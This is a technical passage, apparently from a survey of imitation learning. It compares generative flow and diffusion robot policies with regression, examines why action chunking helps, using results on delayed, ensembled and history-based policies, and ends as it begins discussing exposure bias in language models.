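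Diffusion Policy, which Cheng Chi and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from random noise and turns it into an action through many small corrections. Flow policies are a close relative with simpler mathematics. During training, the program takes a recorded action a, noise z from a standard bell curve and a random time t between 0 and 1, and mixes them:

$$x_t = t\,a + (1-t)\,z .$$

The network takes the mixture, the time and the observation as input and learns to predict a − z, the direction from the noise to the action. To act, the policy starts from fresh noise at t = 0 and follows the predicted direction in steps until t = 1.

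The network trains on squared loss, so it still averages, but it averages directions from a partly formed action. If half of the drivers steer to −1 and half to +1, the average direction is

$$b_t(x)=\frac{\tanh\!\big(tx/(1-t)^2\big)-x}{1-t}.$$

At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and the direction points at 0, the average of left and right. At t = 0.5, a mixture of 0.2 is slightly more likely to have come from a right turn, and the direction points at 0.38. At t = 0.8, it points at 0.999 for the same mixture. Positive noise therefore ends at +1 and negative noise at −1. The policy outputs 0 if it takes only one step, whatever the noise, or if it starts from a noise value of exactly zero.

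### Early successes and their baselines

In one of Shafiullah and colleagues' simulated tasks, a robot had to push two blocks into two squares, and the demonstrations varied in the order of the blocks and in which square each one went to. The Behavior Transformer finished the task in 71 per cent of runs, while the six other methods, including implicit cloning, never finished it. In the simulated kitchen, the Behavior Transformer completed four small tasks in 44 per cent of runs, against 24 per cent for implicit cloning. A plain network trained with squared loss didn't complete any of the kitchen tasks.

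Two other results from Shafiullah and colleagues fit less well with the idea that representing several actions was decisive. In a driving simulator, half of the demonstrations went left around a building and half went right. The plain squared-loss network reached the goal in 98 per cent of runs by always going right, and the Behavior Transformer matched that score using both routes. Shafiullah and colleagues also tested their method with parts removed one at a time. Without the centres, it kept 25 per cent of its score on block pushing and 68 per cent in the kitchen. With the centres but a plain network in place of the transformer, it kept 0 per cent on block pushing and 5 per cent in the kitchen.

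Squared-loss cloning failed every time in Wang and colleagues' obstacle test, which is clearer evidence of averaging on a real robot. Their own method succeeded in 95 per cent of the trials, and a reinforcement learning method trained on the same recordings with added rewards succeeded in 90 per cent. Their method took candidate actions from the recordings, predicted where each would lead, and carried out the one that seemed to end closest to the goal. Each candidate was a single recorded action, so the method avoided averaging without being a generative policy. Wang and colleagues didn't run implicit cloning in this test. In their main comparison on four ordinary tasks, implicit and squared-loss cloning differed by at most one trial in twenty on each task. When they varied the number of demonstrations on two of those tasks, the gaps were sometimes larger, but neither method was consistently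 ahead.

### The same network with and without noise

In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) asked whether generative policies had been outperforming regression (squared-loss cloning) because of their networks. They compared flow policies with regression on 28 common benchmarks, using the same network for both and fixing its noise and time inputs at zero for regression. They did this for each of three modern architectures of about 20 million parameters. The flow policies took nine steps to form an action.

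Flow led by more than 5 per cent on only a few tasks. The table gives success rates for six comparisons, using each method's best checkpoint and architecture. In Push-T, the robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target. Transport requires long, coordinated handling, and Tool-Hang requires very precise insertion.

| Task and input | Regression | Flow |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, object positions | 0.98 | 1.00 |
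| Push-T, object positions | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Transport, object positions | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Transport, camera images | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Tool-Hang, object positions | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Tool-Hang, camera images | 0.44 | 0.78 |

The kitchen result is striking because squared-loss cloning completed nothing there in 2022. The loss function can't explain the improvement, but the two evaluations differ in other ways, including how many actions the policy predicts at once. Flow had almost no advantage on Push-T or Kitchen, even though these were supposed to be the ambiguous tasks.

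The pattern also held for a large pretrained robot model, π0. Pan and colleagues trained it further on 130 tasks with language instructions, once as a flow policy and once as a regression policy. Averaged over four groups of these tasks, the flow policy succeeded 92.5 per cent of the time and the regression policy 90.6 per cent.

### Looking for separate peaks

Pan and colleagues tested whether the flow policies had learned several actions by sampling many times from the policy in situations where ambiguity seemed most likely. In Push-T, they placed the robot on the block's axis of symmetry, where left and right are equally good. In the kitchen, they used the starting position, where several tasks could come first. In Tool-Hang, they chose the moment just before insertion, where people had paused for different lengths of time. The sampled actions formed a single cluster in every situation,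 and in Push-T all the sampled paths went to the same side.

They projected the high-dimensional actions into two dimensions to view them, which can distort clusters. Their next test, which avoids this problem, replaced the policy's random sample at every decision with the mean of 64 samples. For a policy split evenly between −1 and +1, that mean would be close to 0, with a standard deviation of 0.125, so the policy would nearly always steer towards the obstacle.

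| Task | Random sample | Mean of 64 samples | Zero noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Kitchen | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Tool-Hang | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

Using the mean action lowered success only slightly on all three tasks, so sampling among separate peaks can't be what makes these policies succeed. The zero-noise column supports the same conclusion, since a policy with two balanced peaks would output their average when it starts from zero noise. Averaging may still cause small losses.

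Pan and colleagues point out that recordings are sparse in a high-dimensional space, so two people rarely act differently in almost exactly the same situation. A deterministic policy, which gives one action per observation, can therefore learn from demonstrators who disagreed by going left from one position and right from another nearby. In 1,000 kitchen runs, the regression policy completed the tasks in about as varied a set of orders as the flow policy did, because small differences in the situation changed its actions.

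Flow might still have an advantage if it could switch more sharply between such positions. Pan and colleagues prove that this advantage is limited when the distribution of actions for each observation has a single peak. For a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the action can change with the observation at most √(1 + σ²) times as fast as the network's output does, which is 1.005 times as fast when σ = 0.1. In their measurements, actions changed more sharply with regression than with flow.

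### An expert who never varies

Pan and colleagues also removed the ambiguity from the data. They trained a flow policy on human demonstrations, ran it with zero noise so that it always took the same action for the same observation, and kept only the successful episodes. Flow policies outperformed regression policies by 0.78 to 0.58 when trained on the human data, and still did so by 0.72 to 0.64 when trained on these deterministic episodes.

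The gap fell by more than half, from 20 points to 8, so Pan and colleagues understate the change when they call it a slight narrowing. But the 12-point drop can't all be credited to removing ambiguity. The new expert also lacked human jitter and memory, and it was a network of the kind being trained, so it may have been easier for the learners to copy. The remaining 8 points can't come from conflicting actions for the same observation, because there weren't any.

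Pan and colleagues also ran a less prominent experiment that adds ambiguity instead of removing it, on Tool-Hang with networks half the size. They recorded demonstrations from a policy that they occasionally delayed to imitate human pauses, and a second set with both delays and noise. The table gives success rates averaged over the three architectures and several checkpoints.

| Demonstrations | Regression | Flow | Gap |
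|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| Deterministic policy | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Policy with delays | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| Policy with delays and noise | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.11 |

If flow's advantage over regression came from handling ambiguity, the delays should have widened the gap, but they didn't. The averages don't show how much results differed between architectures. With one architecture, regression scored 0.65 on the deterministic data and flow scored 0.54.

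Changing the loss gives weak evidence that averaging still does some damage. Absolute error favours the median, while squared error favours the mean. If 70 per cent of drivers go right (+1) and the rest go left (−1), the best single output is +1 under absolute error and 0.4 under squared error. On Tool-Hang, switching to absolute error raised regression's best score from 0.50 to 0.76 with one architecture and from 0.31 to 0.44 with another, but didn't help with the third. Flow still scored higher with all three. Absolute error also gives less weight to odd recordings, which may be why the scores improved.

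### A second pass over the first guess

If flow's advantage on precise tasks doesn't come from representing several actions, it must come from some other part of the method. Pan and colleagues' candidate is *supervised iterative computation*, in which the network improves its answer over several passes and training gives every pass its own target. They argue that this works only if training also adds noise between the passes. To test the idea, they built a policy with two passes and no randomness when it acts. For observation o and recorded action a, its training loss is

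$$\|\pi(o,0,0)-a\|^2+\|\pi(o,\;0.9a+0.1z,\;0.9)-a\|^2 .$$

The first term of the loss is ordinary regression. In the second, the network receives a shrunken, noisy copy of the demonstrated action and is trained to recover the original. To act, the policy predicts an action, multiplies it by 0.9 and passes the result back through the network, so the same observation always gives the same action.

This *minimal iterative policy* roughly matched flow. Its best score on Tool-Hang was 0.92 from object positions, against flow's 0.86, and 0.76 from images, against flow's 0.78. Pan and colleagues then tested the method's components separately on Tool-Hang, averaging the results over the three architectures.

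| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| One pass, with noise in training | 0.54 |
| Two passes, no noise | 0.54 |
| Two passes with noise, no target for the first | 0.42 |
| Two passes with noise and both targets | 0.80 |

They explain that the noise helps the passes in the same way that disturbed demonstrations help driving. The first guess is never exactly right, so the second pass must be trained to correct wrong guesses.

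Extra passes raise the success rate but barely change the error on the expert's own states. With one architecture, a flow policy succeeded in 6 per cent of Tool-Hang runs when it took one step and 72 per cent when it took three, while its error on held-out recordings went from 0.093 to 0.092. Pan and colleagues therefore looked at states slightly off the expert's path. They took the actions recorded at the nearest expert states and measured how much of the policy's action no combination of them could reproduce. This part was smaller for flow and the two-pass policy than for regression. So extra passes seem to help by changing how a policy acts after it has drifted, which concerns compounding error more than ambiguity. Pan and colleagues say they don't know why extra passes have this effect.

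The two-pass policy shows that a robot doesn't need to represent several actions on these tasks. It is weaker evidence that averaging never hurt regression, because the second pass can undo an average. At the obstacle, the ideal second pass turns an input x into tanh(90x). A first guess of 0.02 becomes an input of 0.018, which the second pass turns into 0.92, nearly a full right turn. A real network may not follow this formula, because its training inputs lie close to −0.9 and +0.9 and almost never near zero. But if it follows the formula even roughly, it steers to one side, whereas regression would steer at the obstacle.

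### Tasks where regression does average

Datres and colleagues trained policies for a real surgical robot to grasp tissue, using demonstrations of two distinct ways to do it. A policy trained by regression averaged the two and never succeeded. One of the generative policies collapsed during training to just one of the two ways, and it succeeded in 85 per cent of trials. As in the driving simulator, a policy that always picks the same valid option can do well.

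They also built four navigation tasks with 2, 4, 16 and 16 valid routes. The policy had to output an entire 60-step path from one image, so it couldn't drift to one side and continue from there. Regression failed completely on all four tasks. The generative policies found most of the routes, but succeeded in only 37 to 52 per cent of runs on the two tasks with 16 routes.

One reason is that a smooth function can't jump. Suppose a policy turns noise z into a steering value of Lz, cut off at −1 and +1. Any noise between −1/L and 1/L then gives a value in the gap. With L = 2 this happens 38 per cent of the time, with L = 10 it happens 8 per cent of the time, and with L = 100 it happens 0.8 per cent of the time. Datres and colleagues prove a general limit. If the action changes at most L times as fast as the noise, and the valid sets of actions are at least Δ apart, the number of sets that each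 get a probability above τ is at most

$$1+\left\lfloor \frac{2\big(\sqrt{2\pi}\,|\Phi^{-1}(\tau)|+1\big)}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\tau}\cdot\frac{L}{\Delta}\right\rfloor ,$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. For two sets with more than 40 per cent each, L has to be at least 0.31Δ. This is necessary but far from sufficient. At the obstacle it allows L = 0.61, where the simple policy above would put 90 per cent of its actions in the gap.

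In the experiments, the ratio of the measured slope between routes to the distance between them was 7.9 and 17.7 on the two easier tasks, where a flow policy succeeded almost every time. On the tasks with 16 routes, the ratio was 2.6 and 1.7, and success was below 50 per cent. Those tasks are also harder in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that smoothness caused the failures, but it is a reason to be cautious about training methods that make networks smoother to keep them stable.

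Policies with a hidden code have a different limit. During training, an encoder sees the recorded action and can store "left" or "right" in the code, but the loss increases by β for each unit of information stored. A choice between two equally likely sides takes log 2, or about 0.69 units. At the obstacle, ignoring the choice gives a squared loss of 1, so storing it lowers the total loss only if 0.69β is below 1, which means β must be below about 1.4. This threshold depends on the scale of the loss. ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers), a policy for two-armed robots, uses β = 10 by default, and Datres and colleagues conclude that this probably leaves it with a single mode.

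### Ambiguity in the task, the recordings and the policy

A task can have several good solutions even if the recordings contain only one action for similar observations. Datres and colleagues estimated how many separate groups of actions the recordings contain for similar observations, and averaged the estimates over each dataset. The table lists these averages alongside what the trained policies did.

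| | Task | Groups in the recordings | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | Left and right equally good | 1.0 to 1.1 | Flow goes to one side |
| Kitchen | Several possible orders | 1.1 to 1.2 | Flow samples form one cluster |
| Tissue grasping | Two ways to grasp | 1.5 to 2.3 | Regression averages and fails |

The lower and upper figures come from looking 10 or 30 steps ahead, and for tissue grasping, looking further ahead reveals more ambiguity. Averaging the estimate across states can also hide rare decisions. An estimate of 1.1 could mean that one state in ten has two groups, and a single bad averaged action at such a state could still ruin an episode.

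Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, explain how the variety in a demonstrator's actions gets lost. An ordinary recording contains only the action the demonstrator took at each moment, not the others they might have taken. A large enough diffusion policy then memorises one action per observation. If it reproduces the recorded actions exactly, it is as far from the demonstrator's distribution as the recordings are.

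They tested this on an artificial task with four equally likely groups of valid actions, first recording 1,000 actions in total. With one action for each of 1,000 observations, the policy put all of its valid actions in a single group. With 100 actions for each of 10 observations, it spread them evenly over all four. When they raised the total to 100,000, the policy with one action per observation caught up, because it could learn the alternatives from neighbouring observations. The problem is therefore specific to sparse data, which they argue is usual in robot learning.

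The lost variety matters most when another program chooses among the actions a policy proposes. Suppose a box can be grasped in four ways, but only one, chosen at random, works each time. A policy that always proposes the same grasp succeeds a quarter of the time, however often it is sampled. If it proposes all four equally often, ten samples include the right one 94 per cent of the time. Chew Chia and colleagues found a similar benefit in a two-dimensional simulation of unloading a truck. At randomly chosen moments, they had the demonstrator, a planning program, generate ten actions instead of one, while keeping the size of the dataset fixed. The resulting policy did much better when a search picked the best of its samples, and better again when they trained it on the search's choices. Adding noise to an ordinary policy helped less. Collecting the data took about 30 times as much computing,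 and the method needs a demonstrator that can give several actions from the same state. A planner or simulator can do this, but a person guiding a real robot usually can't restore the exact state.

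## Why predicting several actions helps robots

Most recent robot policies, generative or not, predict a chunk of actions from each observation and carry out several of them before observing again. A chunk is a short piece of a trajectory, usually lasting a second or less, so chunking is the most widely used form of sequence imitation in robotics. If chunks help because they are sequences, their success is evidence for imitating trajectories instead of single actions. Three recent studies suggest that much of the benefit has other causes, though they disagree about which.

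### ACT and the original reasons for chunks

Tony Zhao and colleagues introduced ACT in 2023. ACT and Diffusion Policy made action chunks popular, and Lazzati and colleagues write that nearly every large robot-policy project they know of has used chunks since.

Zeng and colleagues summarise the reasons the designers of these two policies gave. A policy that decides once every ten steps makes a tenth as many decisions, which should give errors fewer chances to compound. People pause while they demonstrate, and a chunk of predicted actions can contain a whole pause. Chunks also make the motion smoother, let the robot keep moving while the network computes, and avoid the causal confusion that a longer history can bring.

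These reasons lead to different predictions. Computing time can't explain any gain in a simulator, because the simulation doesn't advance while the policy computes. If pauses and other uses of memory are the main reason, chunks should stop helping when the expert has no memory. If fewer decisions are the reason, a policy that decides at every step shouldn't perform as well as one that uses chunks.

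A robot can execute fewer actions than the policy predicts in a chunk, so experimenters can vary the execution length and the chunk length separately. With human demonstrations, success usually rises with the execution length up to a point, then falls because the robot reacts too late to its own mistakes.

### Removing the expert's memory

Zhang and colleagues tested chunks on Tool Hang, the precise insertion task, using a deterministic expert that had no memory. They trained policies that observed the full state on 100 expert trajectories to predict 4, 8, 16 or 32 actions, and varied how many of those actions the robot carried out. The number predicted had some effect, but carrying out slightly more actions before the policy received a new observation improved success drastically. Because the expert had no memory, memory can't explain this gain. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to stability,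 as in their proofs. In a similar test with 50 trajectories, adding noise to the expert's controls during the demonstrations also helped, and it could be combined with chunks.

Zeng and colleagues reached a different conclusion by changing the expert. Their policies saw two camera frames, predicted 15 actions and carried out between 1 and 15 of them. In the main test, a simulated arm had to pick up a table leg, insert it into a table top and screw it in. One scripted expert chose its movements from the current and previous states, which the policy could also see. A second expert used the same script with added behaviour that depended on information hidden from the policy. It shifted its planned route by hidden offsets, waited up to 16 steps before moving on, and repeated its alignment movements a hidden number of times.

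With 200 demonstrations from the expert without memory, the policy succeeded most often when it made a new observation after every action, and success fell almost steadily as the execution length grew. With the added behaviour, success first rose with execution length and then fell, as it did with a human demonstrator. Because the same script produced both sets of recordings, this is good evidence that an expert's memory can make longer executions useful. The added behaviour probably also spread the recordings over more states, which should make drift less of a problem.

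In three other tasks (Push-T, the kitchen, and inserting a gear), an execution length of one again worked best when the demonstrations came from an expert without memory. But these comparisons changed more than the expert's memory. In the gear task, Zeng and colleagues added noise to the memoryless expert's actions so that the recordings would include imperfect insertions, and adding such noise is itself a way to reduce drift. In the kitchen, the policy that learned from the memoryless expert also received a label with the order of the tasks, which the policy that learned from people did not.

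### How much data the policy has

The amount of data may explain much of the disagreement with Zhang and colleagues. When Zeng and colleagues trained on only 100 demonstrations from the memoryless expert, the best execution length was four. With 200 it was one, and going from 200 to 1,000 made only a slight difference. The Tool Hang tests used 50 and 100 trajectories, a range where chunks protected a policy against drift even in the experiments by Zeng and colleagues.

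Zeng and colleagues suggest another explanation. The Tool Hang expert succeeded only about 70 per cent of the time, and they argue that discarding its failures could have made the remaining demonstrations non-Markovian. This is hard to accept if the expert is deterministic, because it then takes the same action in a given state whether or not the episode later succeeds. Discarding episodes therefore can't make its recorded actions depend on the past. It can only leave fewer recordings of difficult states, which would make drift worse and so support Zhang and colleagues' explanation.

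Lazzati and colleagues also found that the advantage of chunks shrinks with more data. On Libero-90, chunks beat single actions by 39 percentage points with 10 demonstrations per task, by 31 with 25 and by 20 with 50. More demonstrations wouldn't supply a missing memory, so part of the gap must come from having too few demonstrations. However, chunks already succeeded 89 per cent of the time with 50 demonstrations, which left them less room to improve than single actions had.

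The table-leg task also tested drift more directly. After the three rounds of HG-DAgger corrections, success rates shifted slightly in favour of shorter execution lengths for policies trained on the expert without memory, but did not shift noticeably for those trained on the expert with memory. Zeng and colleagues ran the rounds separately for five execution lengths and both experts, so one person had to mark where each of 1,500 failed episodes went wrong.

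They also added noise to the controls of the expert with memory. Moderate noise raised success at an execution length of one and at lengths of eight or more, without clearly favouring either. They don't treat this as a clean test, partly because the later actions in a recorded chunk respond to random pushes that came after the observation, which the policy can't foresee.

### Acting on an old observation

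When a robot carries out a chunk of ten actions, the tenth relies on an observation nine steps old. Lazzati and colleagues asked whether chunking might help because of the old observation rather than the commitment to a sequence. They trained diffusion policies to predict 20 actions and ran the same networks in several ways. A single-step policy makes a new observation at every step and carries out only the first predicted action. A delayed policy carries out the action the network predicts for the present moment from an observation a few steps old.

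The table gives success rates in per cent. The first two rows cover sets of tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, and the others cover single tasks from the Robomimic benchmark, with 200 demonstrations each.

| | Single-step | Chunks | Delayed | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Libero-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 |
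| Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On Libero-90, the delayed policy beat chunking even though it made a new decision at every step, so the success of chunking there can't depend on making fewer decisions. Training on sequences wasn't essential either, since a policy trained only to predict one action from an observation five steps old did about as well as one trained to predict 20 actions. Training on chunks did help when the robot executed only the first action of each chunk before observing again.

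The pause at the drawer handle shows how a policy can use a delayed observation in place of memory. Suppose the expert always waits five steps and then pulls, and the policy acts on an observation from five steps ago. While the expert waits, the old observation still shows the arm approaching the handle. When it first shows the arm at the handle, the arm has been there for exactly five steps, and the right action is to pull. The delayed policy can therefore reproduce the pause every time from a single frame.

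A chunk of ten does this less reliably. If chunks start at arbitrary moments, there is a 40 per cent chance that none starts during the six decisions that look the same, in which case the chunk that started earlier can contain the whole pause. Otherwise the policy has to guess how much of the pause remains, and it is right one time in six. Its overall chance of success is 0.4 + 0.6/6 = 50 per cent, compared with 6.7 per cent for the single-step policy. This may partly explain why the delayed policy did better than chunks on Libero-90.

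Delays hurt performance, most clearly on Tool Hang. A delay of two steps gave the 51.6 per cent in the table, but a delay of four steps gave only 36.1 per cent. A policy that always acts on an old observation can't quickly correct a tool that is slightly out of line.

### Many predictions for the same action

To find out what chunks add on Tool Hang, Lazzati and colleagues randomised the delay. At each step, the policy draws a number from 0 to 9 and acts on the observation from that many steps ago. These observations are about 4.5 steps old on average, the same as with chunks of ten actions. But consecutive actions usually come from different predictions, so the robot never commits to a sequence. This policy came within four percentage points of chunks on every task and beat them on Libero-90 (last column of the table).

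The same pattern appeared on a real robot arm, which had to put a carrot in a bowl, take bread out of a toaster and put sushi in a cup. Lazzati and colleagues collected 50 demonstrations of each task and ran each policy 50 times. Single-step policies did poorly, and policies that predicted chunks of actions did much better. Policies with a fixed delay fell in between, and those with random delays matched or slightly outperformed the chunked ones. Every policy, including the single-step one, used observations at least one step old, to leave time for computing.

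Another simulated test gave the robot no new observations during a chunk but sampled each action separately. For each of the ten actions, the policy drew a new chunk from the same old observation and used only the action for that step. Success on Tool Hang was 75.2 per cent, the same as with ordinary chunks. This limits what the test can show, because the policies' action distributions rarely had more than one peak, so a new draw from the same observation would usually have been close to the first.

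Lazzati and colleagues explain the remaining advantage of chunks by comparing a chunked policy to an *ensemble*, a group of predictors that is more accurate together than its members are on average. A policy that predicts 20 actions learns 20 ways to predict the same action, one from the current observation, one from the observation before it, and so on, and each may have its own errors.

For example, suppose each of ten delays has a constant error of size e, with its direction, left or right, set at random for each delay. A policy that always uses the same delay is off by 10e after ten steps. A chunk uses each delay once, so the errors partly cancel and typically add up to √10 e, or about 3.2e. If the policy instead picks a delay at random at each step, it sometimes repeats one, and the typical total is about 4.4e. Real errors are less constant and less independent, but the calculation shows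 how the errors of different predictors can cancel over time even if the robot never averages their predictions.

Lazzati and colleagues found direct support by training networks from different random starting weights on the same demonstrations, then combining them in groups of five. When the networks predicted chunks of actions, combining them raised success from 75.2 to 87.6 per cent on Tool Hang and from 12.6 to 41.5 per cent on Transport. A group of policies with a two-step delay reached 84.9 per cent on Tool Hang, compared with 51.6 per cent for a single such policy. The group's observations were no more recent than the single policy's, so fresher observations can't explain its advantage.

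The best way to combine a group's predictions is less clear. Averaging the predictions from different delays lowered the error on held-out recordings almost as much as a real ensemble did. But on Tool Hang the averaged policy succeeded only 42.2 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for choosing a delay at random. The five networks with a delay of two steps also did better on that task when the robot picked one at random at each step (84.9 per cent) than when it averaged them (62.7 per cent). On Transport, groups of chunked policies did better with averaging. With chunks of ten, averaging succeeded 41.5 per cent of the time and random choice 22.8 per cent.

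Cancelling errors therefore can't fully explain the results on Tool Hang, since averaging should cancel them at least as well as random choice. Random switching may also help a robot that has stopped just before an insertion to start moving again, because it may switch to a prediction that continues the motion. The experiments don't test this. If it is right, part of the apparent ensemble effect involves pauses, and therefore the expert's memory.

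### How much of the gain comes from memory

Zeng and colleagues conclude that an expert's memory affects the best execution length more than compounding errors do. Lazzati and colleagues agree that memory contributes, but across the Libero-90 tasks they found little correlation between the expert's use of memory and the gain from action chunks. Chunks raised success considerably even on some tasks where the current observation predicted the expert's actions about as well as any older observation.

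The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different quantities. The expert's memory could determine whether the best execution length is one or six, while something else determines how many percentage points the robot gains by using that length. The evidence also differs, because Zeng and colleagues deliberately changed the expert's memory, while Lazzati and colleagues compared tasks that also differ in length, precision and difficulty.

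Their measure of memory also has a weakness. For each task, they subtracted the best delayed policy's prediction error from the single-step policy's, averaging over all steps, so a short pause hardly affects the result. If the single-step policy's error triples during a six-step pause in a 150-step episode, its average error rises by only 8 per cent, yet whether the robot opens the drawer may depend on that pause. In the drawer task, the two policies' errors did differ mainly around one moment. A measure that gave more weight to such moments might correlate better with the gain.

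Another result from Lazzati and colleagues suggests that pauses matter. They tested π0.5, a large pretrained robot model that its developers had trained further on Libero, both as a single-step policy and with chunks. On three sets of tasks, single-step execution succeeded 91 to 97 per cent of the time, and chunks of ten added only one to eight points. On the same sets, their own networks gained 34 to 38 points. They suspect this is partly because the pauses had been removed from π0.5's training data. But π0.5 was also much larger and had been trained on other robot data as well, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

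The gain from chunks may also depend on the demonstrators. On the Square task, it was 16 points when one experienced operator made the recordings and 32 points when several people did. Several people bring different habits and pauses, but they may also move less precisely, so this comparison doesn't show whether memory or skill explains the larger gain.

Part of the disagreement may come from differences in the policies' observations. Lazzati and colleagues' Robomimic policies received a single observation with positions but no velocities, so a single-step policy couldn't distinguish a moving arm from one that had just stopped. The two frames used in Zeng and colleagues' experiments contain some of this information. Single-step execution was therefore at a greater disadvantage in the Robomimic tests, where velocities could have helped as well as an observation from another moment.

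The network's design can also change how much chunks help without changing which execution length is best. On one version of Push-T, Zeng and colleagues trained two designs on the same human demonstrations and with the same two frames. Both designs did best at an execution length of four or five, but one did substantially better than the other at a length of one. Zeng and colleagues think the better design coped better with drift.

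### Looking further back

Lazzati and colleagues doubt that giving a policy a longer history would make chunks unnecessary, as one would expect if chunks help because the policy lacks a memory. They write in a footnote, without giving success rates, that policies with a history typically perform very poorly in practice and that delayed policies do much better. They think this is because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so a policy needs far more data to learn from them.

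Zeng and colleagues had more success. On the table-leg task with 200 human demonstrations, the best execution length fell as the policy saw more frames, from six with two frames to one or two with 16 or 20. The other simulated tasks showed the same trend, though on one version of Push-T longer histories lowered success substantially. Zeng and colleagues suspect causal confusion there, because the simulator's plain images made unrelated states look alike.

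More data made a longer history more useful. With 200 demonstrations from the scripted expert with memory, policies with long histories did worse when they carried out fewer than four actions at a time. With 1,000, the best policies used 12 to 20 frames of history, carried out fewer than four actions at a time and succeeded 93.2 per cent of the time, compared with 90.6 per cent for the best policy with two frames. The 2.6-point gap is only about one and a half standard errors for 500 test episodes per policy, and each figure is the best of several settings, so the evidence is stronger for the change in the best execution length than for the gain in success.

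They also tested two delicate tasks on real two-armed robots. In one, the robot had to tip exactly one pill out of a bottle. In the other, it had to slide a paper slip, without creasing it, into a bag barely larger than the slip. They trained on 516 demonstrations of the first task and 540 of the second, and ran 20 trials for each setting. The table gives success rates in per cent for execution lengths of 2, 4 and 8.

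| Frames seen | Pill: 2 | Pill: 4 | Pill: 8 | Paper: 2 | Paper: 4 | Paper: 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 60 | 75 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 8 | 90 | 80 | 60 | 85 | 70 | 55 |
| 12 | 75 | 70 | 60 | 75 | 65 | 65 |

The robot did best on both tasks at the longest execution length when it had two frames, and at the shortest when it had eight. Quick reactions help in both tasks. In the pill task, for example, the robot has to stop tipping as soon as one pill falls out. However, 20 trials are too few to show which approach is better overall. At their best settings, eight frames beat two by 18 successes to 15 on the pill task and by 17 to 16 on the paper task, which could easily be due to chance. The clearest difference is on the pill task at an execution length of two, where using eight frames instead of two raised the number of successes from 10 to 18.

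Success at the shortest execution length was lower with 12 frames than with eight, which fits the argument that longer histories need more data. Zeng and colleagues had about ten times as many demonstrations of each real task as Lazzati and colleagues had of each Libero task. In several experiments they also used a network built for long histories, with one image encoder for the latest two frames and another for the whole history. During training, they randomly blanked out the first encoder's output so that the policy couldn't rely on the latest frames alone. A long history could plausibly fail with 50 demonstrations and an ordinary network but help with 500 demonstrations and a network suited to it. Running both sets of policies on the same tasks with the same data would test this, but nobody has done so.

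The choice of checkpoint may also have affected the results. Zeng and colleagues saved many versions of each network and tested the five with the lowest validation loss. Policies that took a new observation after every one or two actions did best with less training, as did policies with long histories on some tasks. On the pill task, using the last checkpoint lowered success by up to 40 per cent. A study that trains every policy for the same long time can therefore make frequent observation and long histories seem worse than they are.

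### Control rate and computing time

The experiments with delayed policies used control rates of 15 to 20 actions per second. At 50 to 60 actions per second, Lazzati and colleagues found that delayed policies no longer performed as well as policies that predict chunks. Performance improved significantly when they treated each group of five actions as one, which lowered the rate to 10 to 12 decisions per second.

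Predicting several actions may help robots because of how people move. Studies of human movement find that people make roughly 2 to 10 visually guided corrections per second, so a recording with 50 actions per second contains several actions for each human decision. At such rates, predicting a short sequence as a unit seems to matter, though a sequence of five actions lasts only a tenth of a second.

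Chunks also remain useful when computation is slow. A robot can drift while it waits for its next instruction, and the expert's recordings contain no such waits. In their real-robot tests, Zeng and colleagues stored the processed camera frames to avoid processing them again. They also blended the end of each chunk into the next one, aiming at the action 180 milliseconds into the new prediction. Even a policy that takes a new observation every 0.2 seconds therefore needs a short chunk to keep the robot moving while it computes.

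## Language models: training on given text, running on their own

A robot policy needs a lot of data to make good use of a long history. Language models have that much data and always act on the whole history. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) describes writing text as imitation learning. The state is the *prefix*, which is the prompt plus the text so far. The action is the next *token*, a word or a piece of a word, and the policy is the model's probability for each possible token. The transition appends the chosen token to the prefix. Training on human text, or on text from a stronger model, is behaviour cloning with log loss.

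In some ways writing is easier to imitate than driving. Tokens come from a finite list, so the learner's action can match the expert's exactly. The next state is always the text so far plus the chosen token, and a model can practise writing without risking a collision. Imitation is still difficult because the training text doesn't show how a person would continue a prefix that no person would have written.

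### Exposure bias

During training, the model predicts each token from a prefix that someone else wrote, but when it runs, it has written most of the prefix itself. This mismatch is called *exposure bias*. The worry is that one odd word can cause compounding errors, just as a small steering error can.

*Scheduled sampling*, which Samy Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2015, replaces some words of the recorded prefix with the model's own predictions, and more of them as training goes on. The target is still the next recorded word, which may no longer fit. Suppose the recorded sentence is "She drove home by car" and the model puts "by" in place of "home". The next target is still "by", so the model learns to write "She drove by by". Pomerleau avoided this problem with ALVINN by computing a new steering angle for every shifted image. If the model wrote every earlier word, the target would depend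 only on the prompt and the position in the sentence, and the best policy would ignore what it had just written.

Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to train on a score for the finished text. A summary might be rewarded for the phrases it shares with one written by a person. The model writes the whole text itself, so the reward falls if an early word leads to mistakes later on.

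Neither proposal showed how much damage exposure bias does. Tianxing He and colleagues argued in 2019 that language models can recover from flawed prefixes, and Arora and colleagues tried to measure the damage. Their learner was the smallest GPT-2 model, with 117 million parameters, and their expert was a GPT-2 model trained further on Wikipedia articles. They gave the learner the first 50 tokens of each of 20,000 passages and let it continue up to a length of 512 tokens. At each prefix, they measured how far the learner's next-token probabilities were from the expert's, both on the original passages and on the learner's own text.

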